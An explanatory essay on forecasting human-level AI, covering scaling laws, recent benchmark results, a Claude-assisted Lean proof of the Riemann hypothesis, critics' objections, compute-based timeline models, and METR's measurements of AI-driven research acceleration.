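N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A token is a word or a piece of one, about three quarters of an English word on average. L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. A model with loss L typically gives the correct token a probability of e^−L. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

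Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94, which corresponds to a typical probability of 14.4%. Ten times as many weights and ten times as much text would need about 100 times the compute and lower the loss to 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. The typical probability would rise to 16.3%, and even perfect training could not raise it above 18.5%.

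These constants are less certain than they look. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, refitted the published data and put E at about 1.82, slightly above the loss that the original formula predicts for the larger model. The general shape of the curve has held up better, and it has been useful for deciding how to divide compute between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most additional compute to make models larger, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that training data should grow as fast as model size. Their model Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, with a quarter of the weights and over four times the text, and it beat Gopher on almost every test.

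A developer who knows that the typical probability will rise from 14.4% to 16.3% still doesn't know what the new model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most of that text has nothing to do with any particular skill. Even steady improvement at a skill can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right 80% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, that rises to 60%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this point in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), and showed that many apparent jumps disappear when answers get partial credit. This explains jumps that have already happened but doesn't predict which skills will come next, so researchers have to train the model and test it.

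### Games without instructions and very hard mathematics

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that come without instructions. It belongs to a series of tests that François Chollet designed to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, tries out a few possible actions, and has to work out what they do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The score depends on both success and the number of actions. For each level, the number of actions a person needs is divided by the number the system needs, and the result is squared, so a system that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%.

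No leading model reached 1% on the test when the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the program that shows the model the game, keeps a record of what has happened and passes on the model's moves. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so the foundation uses it for fair comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness lets a company manage the model's record of the game in its own way, and OpenAI had designed features for this.

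The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with Claude, but 99.9% seems a fairer measure of whether a machine can learn these games about as efficiently as people do, since people also play with their own memories. Better record-keeping raised the same model's score by 37 points, which suggests that much of its remaining weakness was in handling a long history. The foundation has said that it does not claim Astra is AGI, and the games are small, closed environments where a mistake wastes one move.

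FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch, with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set of 43. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set too easy to distinguish between the best models. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the early scores partly reflect faulty questions. OpenAI also paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems, although Epoch held some back. Neither caveat could explain a rise from 5% to nearly 98%. The larger limitation is that somebody had already solved every problem in the set.

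### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s and so on. He extended it to complex numbers and conjectured that, apart from zeros at the negative even integers, it is zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. This would limit how far the count of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) gives the example of the primes below one million. There are 78,498, and Gauss's method estimates about 78,627, which is 129 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one million can't exceed about 550, and a similar limit holds for every larger number.

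On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's AI model, Claude. It is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A small program called a kernel tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so checking the proof doesn't require trusting Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

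However, a kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Mathematicians had already dealt with this risk. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe writing a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, before there was a proof they could tailor it to.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. They report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matches Mathlib's statement. Lean's official kernel and several other checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. All the checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious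 code hidden in the library could not have interfered.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of the checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), it shows that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. A Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), adds that some repeat checks were still running on 22 November, but none of the finished ones had found a mistake. The communities' certificate names only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's log also covers the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, but not the still broader families that number theorists study.

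The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not yet recognised the proof. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that these rules come from "a pre-AI era" and that it hasn't decided what to do, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

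It is harder to say how much of the work Claude did. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had produced a related result. According to Alpöge's account of the November proof, summarised in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* judges that this result, unlike other recent ones by AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. The proof is therefore excellent evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what a machine can do unaided, as the survey definition of HLMI requires.

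No one yet understands the proof, either. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, says mathematicians know it is correct but don't know what it is. According to Datta, one team has compressed it to some 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, which ought to help. Alessandro Maria Masullo also wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier. Mathematicians are still working through it. If he can close its gaps, people will have reached the same result without AI at about the same time.

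Critics often say that networks only recombine what people have written, so it matters for the learning claim whether Claude had to invent new mathematics. In October OpenAI had announced an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from where they would add the most error to the estimate of the primes. Human experts have since analysed that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford recognised many ideas in it that people had toyed with but never combined. At first glance, he thinks the full proof uses "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much is new theory and how much is existing technique. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes the mathematician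 Terence Tao as saying that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" and reports that he compared the work to strip-mining.

Tao's complaint is about what mathematicians got out of the proof, and it could be right even if Claude is as capable as it looks. Few people expected a proof so soon, and it shows that networks can do long, exact reasoning on problems nobody has solved. But mathematics suits them unusually well, because Lean can check every attempt a model makes. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. In that case, models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with practical tasks such as planning a wedding.

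### Learning on the job

Today's language models mostly don't learn from experience on the job, as a wedding planner does when she remembers that the florist was late last time. Hassabis puts this ability, called continual learning, at the top of his list of what is missing. He has also named better memory, long-term planning and consistency.

The hill-walking network shows why this is difficult. In summer it learned to allow 12 minutes per kilometre and 10 minutes per 100 metres of climb. If its programmers then train it only on winter walks through snow, where the right numbers are 18 and 15, its weights will move to those numbers and it will no longer give the right times for summer. To handle both seasons, it needs another input for the season and training that keeps mixing in old walks. Large networks have far more room for separate skills, but new training can still damage old skills,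 a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Companies therefore usually leave a model's weights unchanged after release. Instead, they give the model notes or a long record of earlier work to read each time it starts.

A model that reads its own notes can continue a project for days, and better record-keeping raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. But a bookkeeper who has spent a year with a firm knows much that she never wrote down, such as which supplier's invoices to double-check. It isn't clear whether enough notes could replace this kind of knowledge or whether the model's weights have to change. The results of 2026 have made it more credible that notes could be enough, but they all come from single games or single projects, so they don't show that a model can get steadily better at a job over a year.

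Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left the company, gave Patel a similar list in October 2025. He said AI agents lacked continual learning, couldn't use computers well, didn't handle enough kinds of input besides text, and weren't intelligent enough. He expected fixing these problems to take about a decade. His complaint about computer use looks weaker now that Astra has completed 72.6% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, although failing more than a quarter of them would be unacceptable in an office assistant. Of the problems he listed, the lack of continual learning has changed least in 2026.

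### World models and growing errors

LeCun thinks that people and animals have a mental model of the world, which they use to predict what an action will do before they take it. A child knows, for example, that tilting a full cup will spill it. He thinks a system trained to predict words can't fully acquire such a model, because text leaves out most of what everybody knows about the physical world. He has called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

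He proposes to train networks on video and other sensor data without making them predict every pixel, because nobody can foresee details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. His design, the joint embedding predictive architecture, turns the scene into a more abstract description and then predicts the next description, so it can leave out such details. In 2025 his group at Meta trained one such model, V-JEPA 2, on over a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how a robot arm should do simple tasks, such as picking up and moving objects, in laboratories it had no data from.

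LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a Paris company on this view, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. Investors put about a billion dollars into it in March 2026. AMI's models are neural networks too, and LeCun expects machines to match people one day. He disagrees with OpenAI about what networks should train on and what they should predict.

He has also given a mathematical reason for doubting language models. If each token a model writes has a small chance, e, of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and the model can't recover, then the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks quickly as n grows. If Claude had introduced a fatal mistake in one of every million lines of its Lean code, the chance of a correct proof 17 million lines long would have been about one in 24 million.

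The proof exists, so part of the argument must be wrong in this case, almost certainly the assumption that a model has "no way back" from an error. A model that works with Lean can submit part of a proof, read the error message and repair the line. Reasoning models also often detect their own mistakes and start again. The objection about growing errors is therefore much weaker wherever a model can check its work. It still has some force in a negotiation or a medical consultation, where a wrong sentence may do harm before anyone notices. Progress in mathematics doesn't address LeCun's main point about the physical world, since a proof about the zeta function doesn't require knowing what happens to a tilted cup.

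### Novelty and reliability

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence. Developers can give a system any level of skill at a task through enough practice or built-in knowledge. He proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. On this view, a chess program that has played a hundred million games may be less intelligent than a child who learns the rules in an afternoon.

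The results of 2026 have weakened Chollet's objection more than any other, because scores on the test he designed for it rose from under 1% to 62.7% or more within six months. He can still point out that companies knew what kind of games to expect and could practise on similar ones. A system that learns new grid games efficiently has shown less if it trained on many grid games first. But ARC Prize keeps its scoring games private, so Astra must have worked out their rules while playing.

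Sutskever also worries that models generalise poorly. In his interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, only more so. He also described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second. He has concluded that the field needs both more compute and new ideas about how to make models generalise.

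The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since well before ChatGPT that neural networks are unreliable, because they can answer one question brilliantly and the next foolishly, and they make things up with no sign of doubt. He recommends combining them with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules. In September 2026 he still disputed that Astra was AGI. With the Riemann proof, a network did what he had long doubted networks could do. But the proof also supports his recommendation, because a symbolic program checked the result and that is why everyone believes it.

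Most work has no equivalent of Lean, because no program can certify that a lease protects the tenant or that a teacher has explained fractions clearly. The length of task that models can finish has grown quickly, but the writer Ramez Naam sees no upward trend in OpenAI's own figures on real research tasks. Unreliability in fields without easy checks therefore remains a strong objection to present systems, though self-driving cars suggest that reliability can improve with enough work. Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving, told Patel that every additional nine in a success rate, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same effort.

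### A child's words and a model's tokens

Language models need far more text than children do. A child has typically heard or read fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as much.

This comparison leaves out everything a child sees, touches and does. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves together carry around two million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than Llama's training text contains. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to speak well, so the other senses can't explain the whole difference.

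Geoffrey Hinton gave a different reply in 2023, telling MIT Technology Review that people's apparent advantage fades in a fair comparison. An adult who learns a new card game in ten minutes has decades of experience, so she should be compared with a language model that has finished its pretraining. Such a model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its input.

Hinton also thinks brains and language models have solved different problems. A brain has around 100 trillion connections but lives for only two or three billion seconds. That gives it some 50,000 connections for each second of experience, so it has to make the most of very little data. A language model has perhaps a trillion connections and stores far more facts in them than any person knows. Hinton suspects backpropagation may be better than whatever the brain does at packing a lot of knowledge into few connections.

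His reply shows that needing a lot of text isn't a sign of stupidity, but the text still has to be obtained. When it already exists, a company can train a single model on 11 trillion words and sell copies to everyone. When examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or the operations of one factory, a learner that needs fewer of them has an advantage. Models can learn from a few examples in their input, which helps if the new task resembles something in their training.

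### Robots

The shortage of data limits robots most, because written text captures little of what touch conveys, such as how a towel feels. The leading approach, which uses the same general method that produced chatbots, takes a network already trained on text and pictures and trains it further to produce movements. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence put a robot running its π0.5 model in homes that were not in the model's training data. The robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms, though slowly and with frequent mistakes.

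Also in 2025, the company Generalist AI said that it had collected 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of real object handling, and that its models improved predictably with more data, as language models do. OpenAI Five played almost six times that much Dota in a single day. At the end of the year, the winners of a competition with 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulator scored only 26%.

Driving is further along. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 100 million miles by the middle of 2025. But work on them began at Google in 2009, and the cars use detailed maps and laser sensors. If each physical trade needs as much engineering, robots will take over plumbing and nursing much later than models take over programming. This problem doesn't matter for definitions of AGI that cover only cognitive tasks. It does matter for Hassabis's definition, which also requires the physical skill of an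 athlete, and success at writing proofs in Lean doesn't give a network that skill.

### What 76% of the AAAI's respondents doubted

Sceptics often quote a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The survey, published in March 2025 in the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to succeed in yielding AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The 475 respondents were a wider group than the panel itself, which consisted of about two dozen experienced researchers. About two thirds of the respondents worked at universities.

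These 475 people chose to respond, so they may not represent the whole field, and they answered before any of the results of 2026. The bigger problem is that people misread the question, which was whether scaling current approaches would be enough to reach AGI, not whether neural networks could ever reach it, or when. Someone who expects networks to get there after one more invention, such as continual learning, should answer that scaling is unlikely to be enough. LeCun could give that answer while developing neural networks at AMI, and so could Sutskever.

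The phrase "current AI approaches" is also dated. In early 2025, a respondent might have taken it to mean pretraining larger language models, or might have included the reasoning models that companies had just begun to sell. Astra and Claude combine pretraining with a lot of reinforcement learning, long written reasoning, and software that manages their notes. Respondents who agree on everything that has happened since could still disagree about whether it counts as scaling up the approaches of early 2025.

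## How the belief is turned into a date

If the brain is a biological computer today, it was one in 1955 too, so nobody can work out from this alone when AGI will arrive. The learning claim can still change a forecast that somebody has built from other evidence. The effect is easiest to see if a forecaster writes her timeline (a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level) as a weighted sum over three hypotheses:

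- Known methods suffice: more compute, more data and ordinary engineering will turn today's systems into AGI.
- New ideas are needed: trained networks will get there, but only after researchers invent something, perhaps a form of continual learning.
- Not by this route: trained networks will never get there.

The chance of AGI by year t is then

P(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t)

Each w is the probability she gives to one hypothesis, so the three add up to 1. Each F is the chance of AGI by year t if that hypothesis is true.

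Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AGI by 2035 is 90% if known methods suffice, 30% if new ideas are needed and 0% if networks are the wrong route. A cautious forecaster who gives these cases probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20% gets 18 + 18 + 0 = 36%. A confident one who gives them 60%, 35% and 5% gets 54 + 10.5 + 0, or about 65%. They agree about how long each kind of progress would take, but only the confident forecaster thinks AGI by 2035 is more likely than not.

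Sutskever's argument from the brain bears only on the possibility that networks are the wrong route. If it completely convinced the cautious forecaster, and she divided the 20% she gave that possibility between the other two in proportion to their weights, her weights would become 25%, 75% and 0%, and her forecast would rise from 36% to 45%. The split between known methods and new ideas matters far more, and the learning claim doesn't settle it, so on these numbers someone certain of the claim could give any answer from 30% to 90%. Brockman, who thinks text models will be able to do anything humans can, belongs near the top of that range, and Sutskever, who wants new ideas about generalisation, lower down.

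To arrive at figures like the 90% and the 30%, forecasters have compared computers with brains, extended trends in what AI models can do, and recently tried to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Comparing computers with brains

If a network can do whatever a brain does, a forecaster can estimate how much calculation the brain does and when a computer that fast will be affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried this in his 1998 article *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* He began with the retina, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would have to run a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it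 would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec extrapolated the fall in computer prices and concluded that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s.

Shane Legg's early forecast also started from the growth of compute. He has said that he formed it around 2001, after reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and that he expected machines of the 2020s to learn from more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he gave a probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive, with a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming no disruption on the scale of a nuclear war.

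In 2020 Joe Carlsmith made a more careful estimate for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One of his methods was to count the signals in the brain. If the brain has 10¹⁴ connections, each carrying about one signal a second, and imitating a signal takes about ten operations, then imitating them all takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Neuroscientists disagree about all three numbers, so his range for this method was 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough for a computer to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, which he said might be very hard to create.

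Anyone can now buy that much speed. Nvidia's H100 chip, which came out in 2022 and cost about as much as a car, does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that companies use for training. Since computers are already fast enough, the missing part is the software. For a neural network, that software is a set of trained weights, so a forecaster needs to know how much compute the training will take.

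Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, built her 2020 model around that question. A thirty-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second has done about 10²⁴ by that age. Companies have since trained language models with more than ten times that much computation. But networks learn less from each example than children do, so Cotra thought it unlikely that a human lifetime's worth would be enough. At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had done about 10⁴¹ operations. Between the two she placed several estimates for training a network about as large as a brain. These depended mainly on how long the network must act before its performance can be scored, since a task that takes a day to score gives feedback far less often than predicting the next word.

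Cotra weighted the estimates and combined them with forecasts of chip prices, improvements in algorithms and the largest sum anyone would spend on a training run. Her median forecast was about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought AI could transform the world by automating research before it had mastered everything else. She had also become more hopeful about training on short tasks, since language models had learned so many skills that way.

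Cotra now seems to have greatly underestimated how fast algorithms improve. She expected the compute needed for a given result to halve about every two or three years, but Epoch later estimated that for language models it had halved about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the compute needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000. Epoch measured how well models predict text, which isn't the same as ability at work, but even part of the difference between the two rates would make Cotra's date many years earlier.

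Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected this approach in 2021 because nobody knows how many of a network's operations equal one of a brain's. Depending on how good the training method is, a network might need far less compute than a brain or far more. The comparison is most useful against extreme confidence. In 1998 it was a reason to doubt that AGI was imminent, and today it is a reason to doubt that computers are still far too small.

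### OpenAI's argument from growing compute

OpenAI's leaders used compute in a more modest argument in 2018. That May, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. This is the 300,000-fold increase that Brockman described to Congress, equal to about 18 doublings, which take just over five years at that rate.

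In talks the same year, Brockman and Sutskever argued from this that AGI couldn't be ruled out in the near term. They reasoned that deep learning's best results had come with more compute, that chipmakers could keep supplying more of it for several years, and that nobody knew how much AGI would take, so the next few years' compute might be enough.

The argument correctly implies that a forecaster who gives some weight to known methods shouldn't put the chance of success within a few years at zero. But it doesn't establish whether that chance is 2% or 40%, because people who don't know how much compute is enough can't say how likely the next increase is to be enough. Growth in compute also slowed. Epoch's later counts put it at four or five times a year, or 1,000 to 3,000 times in five years.

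### Extending the trend in task length

Forecasters can also extrapolate a trend in what models can do, which doesn't require converting between computing power and brains. The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and plots the model's success rate against the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three collections of tasks, ranging from steps that take a few seconds to eight-hour projects, so that a single chart could cover models as different as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

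METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at 16 hours or more. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year, so getting from 16 hours to a work-year would take about seven doublings (2,000/16 = 125, and log₂ 125 ≈ 7). Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* puts the model's horizon at an 80% success rate at about 4 hours, which is about nine doublings short of a work-year.

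| Doubling time | From 16 hours (50% success) | From 4 hours (80% success) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 20 months | 26 months |
| 4 months | 28 months | 36 months |
| 7 months | 49 months | 63 months |

METR measured two of the three doubling times, 89 days for models since 2024 and, in its original study, about 7 months for the whole period since 2019. The third, four months, is an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he shortened it from 5.5 months. Counting from March 2026, the 50% column reaches a work-year in late 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days, in mid-2028 with four months, or in the spring of 2030 with 7 months.

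METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Hardly any of those tasks are that long, so they can't be used to find the point where a model starts to fail. The calculation therefore starts at the limit of what METR can measure and extrapolates to a value 125 times as large.

It also isn't clear how long a horizon is long enough. Kokotajlo's group was forecasting an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April he cut his estimate of the 80% horizon this would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time, this brings the date forward by about six months, with no change in the measured trend. By August the group was unsure that any finite horizon would be enough (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5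 2026 Timelines Update*). Even a work-year horizon on METR's tasks would leave out most jobs. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that the trend was mainly evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of AGI. That was reasonable when horizons were about an hour and doubled every 7 months, but it is harder to defend now.

The rate could rise or fall. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, but expects a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because of how companies divide their compute. They used to devote little of it to reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount quickly, but once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a reason to expect more money for compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he calculates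 that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, and he leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it accounts for the largest part of that revenue.

### What METR measured inside Anthropic

Extending a trend assumes that progress will continue at a fixed rate, but the rate may rise if AI starts doing the research. In the weighted sum, this would raise the chance of AGI both if known methods are enough and if new ideas are needed, since AI might find those ideas. If the cautious forecaster raised the chance of AGI by 2035 from 30% to 60% for the case where new ideas are needed, her total would rise from 36% to 54%, even if her estimates for today's methods stayed the same.

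The best evidence about this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data on training compute, benchmark scores, algorithms and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

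METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

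The 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first possibility could make the speed-up much smaller. Suppose the index now rises by 19 points a year and rose by 10 before, a 1.9-fold speed-up. If the earlier models were better than their scores and the true earlier rise was 13.5 points a year, the speed-up is only 1.4-fold. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow early growth among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, along with the index's bias towards tasks whose answers are easy to check.

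METR then had to judge how much of the speed-up is due to AI. It is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority, "perhaps ≈80%", of the acceleration in October 2026. But it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. For both to be true, those other causes must have faded while AI's contribution grew. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks a hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted. If some of the early causes are still contributing, AI's share is smaller.

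According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who use the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. They may be wrong, and METR finds such reports hard to interpret. METR also learned in interviews that AI mostly assists people and does little research entirely by itself, though it saw signs that this would soon change.

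Outsiders can't check the 80%. METR let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't public, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that removing them makes METR's work harder to check. METR says that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and that its own staff disagreed about it, so a reader who saw all of it might reach a different number.

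The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious and calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the company's early-warning threshold.

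### The AI Futures Project's new dates

Kokotajlo's group changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report, having already changed them twice in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's forecast ranged from a 10% chance by June 2027 to a 90% chance by October 2070.

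One of the methods in the August update is simple enough to work through. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The group assumes that the uplift minus 1, which is the part AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. If today's uplift is u, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of U, and the doubling time is d, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5 months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, close to what Anthropic's staff surveys implied, the date would be November 2027. A METR study had measured uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought these were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With u = 1.2 and Kokotajlo's other values, the date would be May 2029. People who accept the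 method can therefore reach dates a year and a half apart, depending on which measurement they trust.

On 10 November the group changed its main target to the superhuman AI researcher. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, though they urge companies to do so. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027.

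They translate METR's finding into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This is roughly 80% of a doubling, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. It puts AI's effect on research five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario of very fast progress that the group published in 2025. The update reaches dates for a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| What the forecast extends | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's research judgement, at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
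| Productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extra productivity for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI software | 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The six estimates agree, but they aren't independent. Most of the methods use Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it, so an error in either would move several dates together. Davidson's model also assumes that better software can keep progress accelerating without more chips, which is the point in dispute.

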